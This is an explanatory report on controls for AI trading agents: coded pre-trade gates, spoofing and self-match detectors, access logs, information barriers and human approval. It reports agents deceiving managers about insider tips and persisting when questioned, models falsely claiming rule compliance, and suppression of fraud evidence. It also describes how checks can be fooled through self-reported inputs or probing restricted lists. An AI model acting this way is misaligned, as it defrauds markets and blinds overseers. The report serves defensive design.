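In June 2026, the SEC proposed a small change to Rule 15c3-5 as part of a proposal mainly aimed at repealing Rule 611, which restricts trading at a worse price than another market is displaying (SEC, 2026, *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS*). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) lists the change among the amendments needed to remove references to the repealed provisions. The only such reference in the 2011 text is in an exemption for brokers that route orders between markets on behalf of an exchange, so the checks in the table should stay the same. The comment period ran until 17 August 2026. ESMA's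 February 2026 briefing is non-binding guidance and doesn't change the EU regulation.

### Knight Capital and Citigroup

Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. A technician had installed new software on only seven of the router's eight servers. On the eighth, an old function sent child orders without tracking how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending them after a customer's order was complete. Knight made about 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in 2013, in its first case under Rule 15c3-5.

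A cap on order value is little use against this kind of failure, because each child order can be small. The check that Knight needed compares totals:

shares already traded + shares in open orders ≤ shares in the original order.

The comparison has to run after the router, because the error arose there. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but this limit was not connected to the system that sent the orders. The same comparison is useful for trading agents. In the example, it would stop the execution component from buying more than 27,500 shares, however many orders the component used.

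On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed that figure into the field for the number of units and created a basket worth $444 billion. Hard blocks in the bank's code stopped about $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader was able to dismiss them all. UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

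The sales caused a sudden fall in Nordic share prices. ESMA and national regulators followed up in 2024 by reviewing firms' checks. They found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but set and managed them in different ways, and not always robustly.

The 2026 briefing that resulted from the review distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block stops the order, and no one on the trading desk can override it or get around it by splitting the order into smaller ones. Changing the limit requires a review that involves risk and compliance. A soft block has a lower threshold and gives a warning that the trader may dismiss. ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory for firms that trade algorithmically and strongly recommends soft blocks.

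The regulation allows a firm to send an order that its checks have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the decision, and a designated person must authorise it. If the agent proposing the trade could approve its own exception, the limit would no longer bind it.

Soft blocks are less useful for agents than for people. ESMA recommends requiring traders to take a step, such as re-entering the order's details, before they can dismiss a warning. The delay gives a person time to notice an extra zero. A language model can re-enter the same details immediately and write a plausible reason for continuing. A warning about an agent's order should therefore go to a person or a separate reviewer, and the order should stay on hold until one of them responds.

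### How often models break simple trading rules

Language models still break rules that ordinary code can check exactly. Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, tested this by giving GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 small investment tasks and using code to decide whether each recommendation was valid. The code checked, for example, whether the orders cost more than the available cash, included a forbidden asset or exceeded the allowed number of recommendations.

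Many of the tasks turned on a broker's fee of $2.50 for each $1,000 of an order, with any remainder charged as a full $1,000. For an order worth a dollars, the fee is

f(a) = $2.50 × (a ÷ 1,000, rounded up to a whole number).

The fee on one $900 order is $2.50. Splitting it into two $450 orders raises the total to $5 because the minimum fee applies to each, so the code marks the split as invalid. The code also rejects orders where the minimum fee exceeds 1% of the order's value, so the smallest valid order is $2.50 ÷ 0.01 = $250.

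Both models passed three easy tasks. The researchers then wrote 24 adversarial ones, with cash amounts close to the points where the fee changes. Each model attempted every adversarial task three times with each of three kinds of prompt, or 72 attempts per model for each kind. The table shows the share of attempts that produced valid recommendations.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
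| Task only | 60% | 53% |
| Task and the rules in words | 58% | 57% |
| Task and the fee arithmetic already worked out | 100% | 99% |

Explaining the rules to the models made almost no difference, but supplying the arithmetic removed nearly every error. Barbieri and colleagues conclude that the models fail mainly at computation rather than judgment, so code should do the calculations. This advice seems right, because a program can work out a fee or the largest permitted order exactly, which leaves little reason to let a language model guess.

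The study's explanation for the failures is less certain. It fits GPT-5.5, whose errors with the task-only prompt were 29 costly splits and 18 orders below the minimum size. Claude Opus 4.8 gave no amounts in 30 of its attempts, which accounts for most of its failures. It may have been unable to do the arithmetic, or it may have omitted amounts when its confidence was low. The study was also unlikely to find errors of judgment, because every test had an exact answer. A recommendation to buy shares based on a foolish argument would have passed if the amounts were right.

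The results show that a model can fail often on a simple calculation even after reading the rule, so a rule in the prompt is a poor substitute for a check written in code. The 40% to 47% failure rates don't apply to ordinary trading, because the researchers chose the cash amounts to cause errors. An unnecessary split could also cost as little as $2.50.

A second experiment shows that comparing a proposal with a trusted answer can't replace these checks either. The researchers wrote five simple programs that gave investment advice, four with deliberate flaws, and ran each five times on 120 tasks. One flawed program's choice of assets had 94% agreement with the reference answer, but it split its orders badly, and only 58% of its recommendations were valid. A reviewer who looked only at the choice of assets would have approved the invalid recommendations too. The experiment doesn't measure how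 often real models fail this way, because the researchers built the flaw in.

Code can contain the same mistakes as a model's answer. The researchers' order-planning program originally made unnecessary splits too, for cash amounts between $625 and $1,000. They found the error by running the program on amounts from $250 to $5,000, then corrected it and added an automatic test to stop it from coming back. Coded checks have an advantage over language-model reviewers here because the same inputs always give the same result, so a developer can test every important boundary before the system trades and repeat the tests after each change.

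### Where the checks get their numbers

A coded check is only independent of the proposing agent if its inputs are too. Suppose the concentration check took the existing holding from the trade proposal, and the agent had written zero because its memory no longer contained the earlier purchase. The code would calculate $1,200,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 12% and approve all 30,000 shares. With the broker's figure for the holding, it would calculate 21%. The formula is correct in both cases, but the first result relies on the agent's own figure. The managers in London made a similar mistake when they sent money to Singapore relying on Leeson's figures.

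The check can safely take the order's size and limit price from the proposal. The agent chooses both, and it gains nothing by misstating them if the execution component must send the order exactly as written. The code should get the holding, the equity and the market price from the broker or the exchange, because the agent doesn't control those values.

An agent can make a large order look safe by proposing a stop-loss close to the purchase price. With a stop at $39.90, the 27,500 new shares have a planned loss of only $2,750. This figure is a useful measure of risk only if the execution component places the stop-loss order with the broker and the agent can't cancel it later.

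An agent's confidence in its own trade is the weakest input to a check, because nothing makes the agent state an accurate number. AgenticAITA's confidence gate relies on such scores, which averaged about 0.755, while only 52% of the trades made money. If the scores were meant as the chance of a profit, they were far too high. A better check would replace the stated score with the success rate of the agent's earlier trades at that level of confidence, calculated from the broker's records. It would need a long trading record to be reliable.

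The EU regulation addresses part of this problem by requiring firms to compare their own trading logs with records from exchanges, brokers and other outside parties, in real time when those parties supply the information in real time. For a trading agent, this means checking its own record of the holding against the broker's before each order and stopping if the two disagree.

Checking an order against an outside source doesn't help much if the proposing agent relies on the same source. If the agent and the price-band check use the same faulty price feed, the order will match the faulty price and pass. A second feed would reveal the error, but the code would then have to reject or hold some sound orders when the feeds briefly disagreed.

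News is harder to check this way. In the audit by Barbieri and colleagues, each task came with a fixed list of facts, and the code rejected any recommendation that cited anything else. This catches a model that invents a source, but it doesn't test whether the listed facts are true. If the takeover report were on the list, a proposal citing it would pass even if the report were false.

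## Compliance review: what an order shows and what it hides

A compliance reviewer can answer some questions with just the order and a list. Other questions require knowing everything the account did in the minutes around the order, or what the trader had read.

| Question | Evidence the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Has the firm barred trading in this company? | The order and the firm's restricted list |
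| Would the account trade with itself? | The order and the account's other open orders |
| Is the account spoofing (displaying orders it means to cancel)? | The sequence of orders, trades and cancellations, and evidence of intent |
| Is this insider dealing? | What the trader knew, whether it was public, and whether the trader used it |

### Questions the order can answer

A restricted list names companies whose securities a firm has barred its staff from trading, often because the firm holds confidential information about them. Code can compare each order with the list before the order goes out. It should look up the issuer rather than the name of the security. Otherwise, an agent that can't buy a company's shares could buy options on them.

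A self-match happens when an account's new order trades with one of its own earlier orders. Suppose another agent on the example account has left an order to sell 5,000 of the company's shares at $39.90. The proposed purchase at up to $40 could then buy those shares from the account itself. Code can prevent this by rejecting a purchase if

limit price of the purchase ≥ lowest price among the account's own open sell orders,

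with the reverse test for sales. The test is slightly too strict, because other sellers might have filled the purchase first.

A self-match isn't always an offence. Section 9(a)(1) of the US Securities Exchange Act forbids wash trading, which means trades that leave the beneficial owner unchanged and are intended to create a false or misleading appearance of active trading. An agent that trades against its own order by accident has no such intent, but a gate can block the order without determining its purpose.

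An agent can also claim to follow a market rule while breaking it. In *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), language models traded in a simulated market where code enforced the rules. One rule, based on the Chinese stock market, rejected trades priced more than 10% above or below the previous day's close. DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a share had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and claimed that the order complied with every rule.

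Newer models also broke the rules, GPT-6 Astra in 8% of its orders on average and Claude Fable and Kimi K3 in about 12%. These rates don't describe ordinary trading, because the researchers added two 15% price jumps to trigger the rules, and some prompts left out details the models needed, such as how many shares they had bought that day. Even so, an agent's statement in a proposal that the trade complies is weak evidence that it does.

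### Spoofing and other patterns across orders

A spoofer displays orders to give other traders a false picture of supply or demand. The US Commodity Exchange Act, as printed in Justia's *2024 U.S. Code* (2024), defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". That provision covers futures and similar markets, while for shares US authorities use broader laws against manipulation and fraud. According to *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, a case under any of these laws requires proof that the trader intended to cancel, and civil cases brought by the futures regulator require more than recklessness.

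A single order cannot prove intent. Honest traders also cancel many of their orders, because prices move and old orders become unattractive. A detector therefore looks for a pattern, such as a large displayed order that disappears soon after the account trades in the opposite direction. That pattern gives investigators a reason to look for evidence of intent, which may be in the agent's instructions and logs.

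Language models are not very good at recognising these patterns. Luo and colleagues showed four models 900 trading records, each with up to four neighbouring records on either side, and asked whether each of the 900 belonged to a manipulation scheme. Half of the 900 did. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of manipulative records caught with the share of alerts that were correct, and is 100% for a perfect detector.

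| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% |
| Hand-written rules | 70.0% |
| Simple statistical classifier | 89.2% |

Kimi flagged 92% of the manipulative records, but about four in ten of its alerts were false. All four models had scored 8 to 18 percentage points higher when the account names contained clues to the traders' roles, which real manipulators are unlikely to provide. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on 900 labelled examples from the same simulator, while the models were given none. Still, a firm that has labelled examples should probably train a classifier on them before using a language model to detect spoofing.

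### Gates and detectors in a simulated market

Gates can block sound orders, while detectors raise alerts too late to prevent a trade. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in 1,680 simulated trading sessions with two Anthropic models, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Each session lasted 12 minutes. Every minute, the model received the current orders in the market, its own open orders and trades, and the reasons for any rejections. In half the sessions, it had to buy 40 lots (standard bundles of an asset) cheaply. In the other half, it acted as a market maker, a trader who earns the difference between offers to buy slightly below the market price and offers to sell slightly above it. Some prompts contained only the task, while others added a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

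A detector looked for self-matches and for three spoofing-like patterns. Nandi and colleagues ran sessions with no conduct gates and with a set of gates that

- rejected any order that would trade with the account's own orders,
- limited the size of each order,
- allowed orders to wait at no more than two prices on each side of the market,
- capped the total quantity waiting on each side.

Haiku also ran with a weaker set that left out the cap on total quantity.

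Neither model triggered an alert in the buying task, presumably because the task gave them little reason to place orders on both sides of the market. The table gives the market-making results. Two-sided fills are the number of lots bought or the number sold in a session, whichever is smaller.

| Model and prompt | Sessions with an alert, no gates | Sessions with an alert, full gates | Average fills, no gates | Average fills, full gates |
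|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |

Every alert was a self-match. Without gates, Sonnet traded with itself in a third of the task-only sessions. The gates made that impossible, but they also reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by 3.2 lots per session across both prompts, or about 15%.

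Most of that cost seems unrelated to self-matches. The gates rejected 89 of Sonnet's orders, but only 16 would have traded with the account's own orders. Another 63 broke the limit on the number of prices, and 9 broke the cap on total quantity. Every alert in the study was for a self-match, so a gate that checked only for self-matches would probably have prevented them all at a lower cost.

The conduct reminder lowered Sonnet's alert rate by 11 percentage points across the gated and ungated sessions, without a detectable change in fills. Haiku rarely traded with itself, so the reminder had little to prevent, and it reduced Haiku's fills by 2.8 lots per session, around a fifth of its trading. Haiku also returned more replies that the program couldn't read. Of its 360 market-making sessions with the reminder, 45 were incomplete for this reason, compared with 4 of 360 without it. Nandi and colleagues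 dropped the incomplete sessions from their comparisons, which may have biased the estimate.

The study tested two models from one company, with one wording of the reminder, so the same sentence could affect another model differently. Even with the reminder, Sonnet traded with itself in 2 of 30 ungated sessions, so a developer who wants no self-matches needs the gate.

### When zero alerts are guaranteed

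A self-match detector can't raise an alert if a gate has already rejected every order that would cause one, so the zeros in the table are not evidence that the detector works. Nandi and colleagues prove that one of their spoofing detectors has the same limitation.

Both the gate and the detector compare the account's displayed orders with the market's depth, the quantity that other traders are offering at the best prices. The gate accepts a new order only if the account's total on that side of the market, including the new order, is at most m times the depth at that moment. The detector examines a group of orders on one side when the account trades on the other. It raises an alert if the group's total is at least k times D, where D is the greatest depth at the time the account placed any order in the group. In the study, m was 2 and k was 3. The proof has four steps:

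1. Take the last order in the group to pass the gate. At that moment, the group's total was at most m times the current depth.
2. The current depth was at most D, because D is the greatest depth for any order in the group. So the total was at most m × D.
3. After that, the total could only shrink, as other traders filled the orders or the agent cancelled them. It was therefore still at most m × D when the detector examined it.
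4. Because m is smaller than k, m × D is smaller than k × D. The total can't reach the level that causes an alert.

If D is 10 lots, for example, the gate allows at most 20 and the detector needs 30. The proof assumes that an order can't grow after passing the gate, which is another reason to rerun the checks whenever an agent changes an order.

In 40 sessions with a scripted trader, this detector raised an alert in all 40 without the gate and in none with it. A broken detector would also have raised no alerts with the gate on. To measure the detector's catch rate, a tester has to turn the gate off in a simulation or give the detector recorded sequences that contain known violations. Zero alerts also don't show that the agent behaved well. The log of rejected orders is better evidence of how it behaved. Sonnet had 16 self-matches rejected, so it was still attempting them.

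Traders who adapt to a rule-based detector can evade it. Nandi and colleagues also trained a detector on examples. It caught all the evasive trading in their test but raised false alerts in 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker. They had trained it on similar evasive strategies, so it might do worse against unfamiliar ones.

### Insider dealing

A lawful purchase and an insider's purchase can be identical orders, because the legal difference lies in what the buyer knew. Under Article 8 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation (*Regulation (EU) No 596/2014*, 2014), insider dealing occurs when a person has inside information and uses it to buy or sell the securities it concerns. Article 7 defines inside information as precise information about a company or its securities that "has not been made public" and would be likely to move the price significantly if it were.

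The UK version of the law also prohibits using inside information to change or cancel an existing order, according to the legal commentary on Mondaq. An agent that cancels a purchase after reading a confidential profit warning can therefore break the law without making a trade.

The best-known test of whether a language model would do this comes from *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn. They had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio, pressured it to perform, and gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 bought the shares and, though the prompt hadn't told it to lie, hid the tip when reporting the trade to its manager.

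Researchers still disagree about what this result means. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) objects that the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 had a deceptive aim of its own, because the prompt supplied both the role and the goal. The objection seems fair, but a compliance reviewer has the same problem either way, since the trade was improper and the stated reason for it was false.

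In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario with seven models newer than GPT-4, from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third made the trade and reported it. They tested four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure.

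| Result | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% of runs | 68.2% of runs |
| Misreported the reason | 90.8% of those trades | 91.4% of those trades |
| Kept to the false account when questioned | 96.5% of those reports | 99.8% of those reports |
| Did all of these | 31.0% of runs | 62.2% of runs |

Splitting the work among agents roughly doubled the rate of insider trading. The gap between teams and single agents was widest when the agents had ethical instructions but faced a threat to the organisation's survival. Under those conditions, teams traded on the insider tip and kept up the deception in 80% of runs, 71 percentage points more often than single agents.

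No agent on the team had the job of refusing trades, so this isn't a test of separating proposal from approval. The information agent was told to pass on "public and private market signals", so some of the increase may have come from that instruction rather than from teamwork. An automated judge classified the reports. The models are older and weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

Training can reduce the problem. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none involving insider trading, and then used a smaller honest model to correct the larger ones. The share of team runs with sustained deception fell from 62% to 15%, but a firm could hardly rely on agents that still deceive this often.

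Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested whether 16 recent models would suppress evidence of fraud and harm to protect a company's profits. Most did, although some resisted. The scenario didn't involve trading, so the results don't show how often current models would engage in insider dealing. They do suggest that some newer models still cover up wrongdoing for an employer.

### Why stated reasons are not enough

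Reading the proposing agent's reasons can even lead a reviewer to approve more orders that break the rules. Luo and colleagues asked four models to review 256 orders from earlier simulations, half of which had broken a coded rule or limit. When Claude Fable received the rules, the account's details and the order, it wrongly approved 8 of the 128 bad orders. When it also received the trader's reasons and claim of compliance, it approved 19. Adding an instruction to explicitly check the order reduced this to 2. Claude Fable refused no sound orders in any of these conditions. The reasons and the instruction had no clear effect on the other three models.

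The instruction worked because Claude Fable could check the claims against facts. All the models' wrong approvals concerned limits on cash, holdings or borrowing, which the reviewer could check by comparing the order with the account's details. If an agent writes "I read this in the news" in a proposal, the reviewer can't tell from it what else the agent read. The reviewer can question the agent, but in Onyame and colleagues' study, nearly all the models that had lied about the tip lied again when questioned.

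Agents may be more honest with a reviewer who has other sources of information. Shkolnikov placed two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, in the insider-trading scenario and measured how strongly each favoured denying that it had received non-public information. Gemma's preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know about the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. With negatively phrased questions, the difference was only 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen. Telling the proposing agent that the reviewer can see its reading history may therefore help, but the reviewer still has to look at that history.

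### Was the takeover report public?

The example proposal's only stated reason for buying the 30,000 shares is a news report that another firm is about to bid for the company. For compliance, the reviewer needs to know whether the report was public when the agent read it and whether the agent had read anything else, which are separate questions from whether the report is true.

Suppose the agent's owner works for a bank advising on the bid and has connected the agent to a work email account. The agent submits its proposal at 10:06. Three histories could lead to the same order and stated reason.

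| What the agent read | What the reviewer finds by looking up the report | What a record of the agent's reading adds |
|---|---|---|
| A public article from 10:00 | The article was public | The agent read nothing else about the company |
| A confidential memo at 9:50, with no article until 10:30 | No public article exists yet | The agent's source was the memo |
| The memo at 9:50 and a public article about a rumoured bid at 10:00 | The article was public | The agent also had the memo, which confirmed the bid and its price |

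In the second history, the reviewer can catch the problem by looking for the article, as long as it gets the publication time from the publisher and not from the proposal. In the third, everything in the proposal is accurate. The article exists, was public, and supports the trade. But the memo turned a rumour into a near certainty, and that confirmation wasn't public. A reviewer with only the proposal can't tell this history from the innocent one.

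*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers record agents' work, distinguishes the evidence that supports a decision from the events that influenced it. Very different runs of an agent can produce the same supporting evidence. The proposal lists only that evidence, so the reviewer needs a second record to learn what influenced the decision.

An access log can be that record. It lists each document the agent opened, with its source and the time. The program that runs the agent's tools should write the log, because an agent that writes its own can leave out the memo. The log also has to cover the agent's memory and its messages from other agents. If the agent had read the memo last week and stored a summary, a log of today's documents would not include the memo. In Onyame and colleagues' teams of agents, the agent that made the trade could learn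 of the tip from another agent's message.

Logs need protection against later changes too. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the 71 works they reviewed. Developers may be using them without reporting it, but a firm shouldn't assume that an agent system includes them.

Even a complete log proves only that the agent had the information, while the offence requires using it. A firm could rerun the agent several times without the memo to see whether it still proposed the trade. If it usually did, the memo may have made no difference, though a regulator might not accept this as a defence. It would be simpler to block trades in any company if the agent has opened confidential material about it. Code can then update the restricted list from the access log, and compliance can check the order against that list without tracing where the agent's information came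 from. This policy will block some lawful trades, because some confidential documents have no bearing on the share price.

An information barrier acts earlier, by keeping confidential material away from anyone who trades. Banks have long separated their deal advisers from their traders this way. For trading agents, this means giving the proposing agent an account that can't open the owner's work email, the bank's deal files or another agent's memory. The commentary on Mondaq gives the example of a chief financial officer whose AI assistant can read board papers and merger plans, none of which should reach an agent that manages the officer's investments. The access log can also reveal when the barrier has failed, because it would list any confidential document the agent had opened.

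The compliance reviewer may need to be on the confidential side of the barrier, because the restricted list can reveal that a deal is coming. In that case, it should return only an approval or a refusal. Explaining that it refused a purchase because of a pending bid would pass inside information to the proposing agent. Even an unexplained refusal is a hint, so the agent shouldn't be able to submit dozens of test orders to identify the companies on the list.

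Neither barriers nor logs of the agent's reading can catch a person who uses inside information to steer the agent. Mondaq's commentary describes an executive who tells an agent to keep her employer's shares below 25% of a £1 million portfolio. She holds £250,000 of them. After learning that next week's results will be bad, she moves £200,000 of cash out of the portfolio. The shares now make up 31.25% of it (£250,000 ÷ £800,000), so the agent sells some. The agent has read nothing confidential and has followed its instructions, but the executive may have committed insider dealing. To catch this, a reviewer would need a record of both what the agent reads and the changes people make to its instructions, money and data.

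## Human approval and responsibility for the trade

After code has checked an order and agents have reviewed it, a human approver can still refuse it for a reason that isn't in the system's data. She might think the whole industry is overpriced, or know that the account's owner needs the cash next month. She can also notice that the system has stopped working, which a check on a single order can't reveal. If the trade goes wrong, a regulator can question her. How much she adds depends on what she sees and how many orders she has to judge.

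### What the approver needs to see

The coded checks have cut the example order to 27,500 shares at up to $40 each. Suppose the agent submits it at 10:06 and the approver opens it at 14:00, when the shares trade at $42. If her screen showed only the morning's proposal, she would be reviewing a trade she can no longer make.

| Item | At 10:06 | At 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | $40 | $42 |
| Effect of approving | Buys 27,500 shares at about $40 | Nothing yet, because the price is above the order's limit |
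| Whole holding after the purchase | $2,000,000, or 20% of equity | $2,100,000, or 20.9%, if she raises the price limit to $42 |
| Loss on the new shares if they sell at the $38 stop | $55,000 | $110,000, if she raises the price limit to $42 |
| Last run of the monitoring program | 2 minutes ago | 3 hours ago |

If she raises the price limit, the code has to run its checks again. The account's equity is now $10,045,000, because its existing 22,500 shares have each gained $2, and the concentration check would allow at most

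(20% × $10,045,000 − $945,000) ÷ $42 = 25,333 shares.

The monitoring row matters because some systems keep the stop-loss in their own program instead of placing it with the broker. If that program stopped at 11:00, nothing would sell the shares at $38.

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent whose approval screen shows much of this information. In a demonstration, a rule proposed buying $2,000 of AMD shares after the price fell below $155. The screen shows the price when the rule fired ($154.62), the current price ($164.15), the 6.2% rise between them, the estimated number of shares and whether the market is open. The approver can therefore see that the price has risen back above $155. The listed items don't include the resulting holding, so she would have to look that up elsewhere.

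### AllPath, an agent that revises its own rules

AllPath has run since August 2026, with Zhang as its only operator. It trades a paper account with simulated money at real market prices. A second account copies Zhang's actual holdings but never sends orders, so Zhang has to place any approved trade by hand.

Each trading strategy is a text file containing a thesis (the reason for holding the asset), rules for buying and selling, an authorization level and a status. Ordinary code compares the rules of every active strategy with live prices every 15 to 60 minutes while the market is open. When a rule's condition is met, the authorization level determines whether the program notifies the operator, queues an order for approval or sends the order itself.

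After the market closes, Claude Opus 5 reviews the day. It can read prices, positions and records, and make notes in its memory, but it can't place orders. To change how the system trades, it has to propose a new version of a strategy file, which Zhang calls a self-revision. A separate chat agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, can also propose revisions and orders when the operator talks to it, but neither agent can approve anything.

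#### What the code gates allow

Every order has to pass coded caps on its value and on the number of trades per day. Option purchases also have caps on the price paid and on the account's total exposure to options. The value caps never block an order that closes an option position, because closing it reduces risk and blocking the order would leave the operator unable to exit. The daily cap on trades still applies to these orders, so on a very busy day it could in principle stop the operator from closing a position.

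Revisions go through a different set of gates:

- The strategy file must be identical, byte for byte, to the version the agent was working from.
- The new version number must be higher than the current one.
- Only the thesis and rules may change.

The first gate prevents an outdated proposal from overwriting newer work. Before Zhang deployed the system, an independent reviewer found that approving one could have silently undone a stop-loss change the operator had already approved.

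The last gate keeps an agent from raising its own authority. The agent can tighten a stop-loss, but it can't turn off monitoring or switch a strategy from "ask the operator" to "trade automatically". It can still loosen some of the limits in its trading rules, such as buying only while a position is below 16% of the account. One proposal in August would have raised such limits, and the gates did not block it. The caps on order value and daily trades are safer, since only the operator can change them.

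#### With and without approval

For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve every self-revision. On the evening of 27 August, Zhang changed one setting, and from then on the program applied the nightly agent's revisions automatically if they passed the gates.

| | Human approval, 11–27 August | Automatic approval, 27 August–2 October |
|---|---|---|
| Self-revisions proposed | 6 | 56 |
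| Applied | 4 | 56 |
| Vetoed by the operator | 2 | Not applicable |
| Rejected by the code gates | 0 | 0 |
| Time from proposal to decision | Median 8.8 hours | About 2 minutes |

The agent's first self-revision fixed a unit error in a strategy for Nvidia shares. The strategy expressed its target weight as a decimal, with 0.2 meaning 20% of the account, but one of its rules allowed further purchases while the weight was below 12. The 12 was supposed to mean 12%, but as a decimal it meant 1,200%, so the limit could never stop a purchase. The agent noticed the mismatch and proposed consistent units, and the operator approved the change.

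Both vetoes came after chip shares had risen. The strategies were waiting to buy at lower prices, and the agent proposed buying near the current price instead. The operator believed that the chip industry moves in cycles and preferred to wait for prices to fall again. Neither proposal broke a rule or contained an arithmetic error, so a coded check would not have rejected them. Zhang reasonably treats this judgment as the human's distinct contribution. But the paper doesn't report the account's returns, so we can't tell whether the vetoes were good decisions.

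Some of the 56 later revisions changed important limits, including the prices at which strategies would sell. Four of these changes moved a stop-loss closer to the market, and five moved one further away. The agent also added 19 rules. The operator removed 11 of them after a median of eight days, and a later nightly review removed two more.

Zhang describes this as "oversight moving in time rather than disappearing". That seems fair, but deleting a bad rule doesn't undo the trades it has already made. The 11 removals also don't prove that 11 rules were bad, because four were copies of one rule that the agent had added to four strategies on the same day, and the operator may have removed others while reorganising a strategy.

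A circuit breaker would have required human approval again if the account had fallen by a set percentage from its peak. It never tripped, so the experiment didn't test it.

#### Failures that passed every gate

The operator made his or her most useful discoveries outside the approval queue. At one point, all four live strategies had the status "draft". The monitoring program watched only active strategies, so for days none of their stop-losses worked, while every page displayed them as normal. The gates check orders and revisions, and this failure involved neither. After finding the problem by hand, Zhang added a permanent "not monitored" badge and a line showing when the monitoring program last ran.

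During the automatic period, the broker's system sent replies that reported success but contained no order number, and AllPath recorded the orders as sent. Each rule was supposed to fire only once, so five rules were used up on trades that never happened. The operator noticed this while reading the trading journal, and the program now treats a missing order number as an error.

In another case, AllPath's screen misled the operator by showing the time of an order, 16:27 on a Monday, as the time of the trade. The market had already closed, and the purchase happened at 09:34 on Tuesday. A person asked to approve a sale in between would have seen a position that didn't exist yet.

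Requiring approval for each trade would not have prevented the first two failures. Someone has to check regularly that the system is monitoring what it should and that its records match the broker's. Code can do part of this, for example by raising an alarm if any holding lacks a working stop-loss, but someone first has to realise that the alarm is needed.

#### How far the evidence goes

AllPath offers rare evidence from a running system, but it is a single case in which Zhang built the agent, made the human decisions and analysed them. Zhang wrote down the reasons for the vetoes from memory on 12 September, at least two weeks after the second veto. With only six decisions, Zhang's underlying veto rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

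The two periods also came one after the other, in different market conditions. On the paper account alone, the agent proposed revisions about two and a half times as often after approval became automatic, and there is no way to know how much of the increase came from the new policy. Zhang doesn't claim that either policy is safer. The paper account also had no money at risk, and a person watching her own savings might be more careful, or might panic and override sensible trades.

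### What approval costs

A wait of 8.8 hours is tolerable for a change to a long-term strategy but much harder to accept for an order based on the current price. AllPath's agent wrote in its notes that approvals took roughly 20 to 120 minutes and that the prices of volatile shares moved in the meantime. One rule was meant to sell Micron shares above $1,050, but the sale went through at $1,038, about 1.1% lower. These notes are a language model's summary of a few trades, so they illustrate the cost of delay but don't measure it.

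Delay is most dangerous when an order reduces risk. If the example account's stop-loss at $38 had to wait for approval while the price fell to $36, the loss on the 27,500 new shares would double from $55,000 to $110,000. AllPath can carry out stop-losses without approval. A purchase can wait, but it should expire if nobody responds, rather than go through at a stale price. The approval links in AllPath's notifications work only once and expire after 24 hours.

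The volume of proposals is a separate problem. AgenticAITA's analyst agent produced 144 in five days, or about 29 a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take a person almost two and a half hours a day, and cryptocurrencies trade all night. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The figure suggests that people can cost more than the model they supervise, although a trading agent's costs could be quite different and MongoDB sells technology for such systems.

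Julia Leung, who heads Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission, told a conference that human review of every intermediate step is unrealistic, according to The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026). The Bank of England has also questioned constant human oversight.

#### When the approver always agrees

A person who sees one reasonable proposal after another may start approving them without reading them. AllPath's records show high approval rates. During the automatic period, the operator still had to approve revisions proposed through the chat agent. The operator approved 53 and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced three others. Over the whole study, the operator approved 11 of the 12 share orders that entered the approval queue.

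These numbers don't establish that the operator was rubber-stamping revisions, although they look that way. The operator took part in the chats that produced the revisions and had presumably asked for many of them. The operator also vetoed two of the six revisions that the nightly agent proposed unprompted.

A firm can measure how often a human reviewer catches planted errors, as it would for an agent, using code to block any test order she approves. For the example account, the tester could submit a purchase whose stated reason has nothing to do with the company, or one with a screen showing that the monitoring program has stopped. The firm should also test her at the end of a busy day, since her results from ten careful reviews may not hold for the hundredth.

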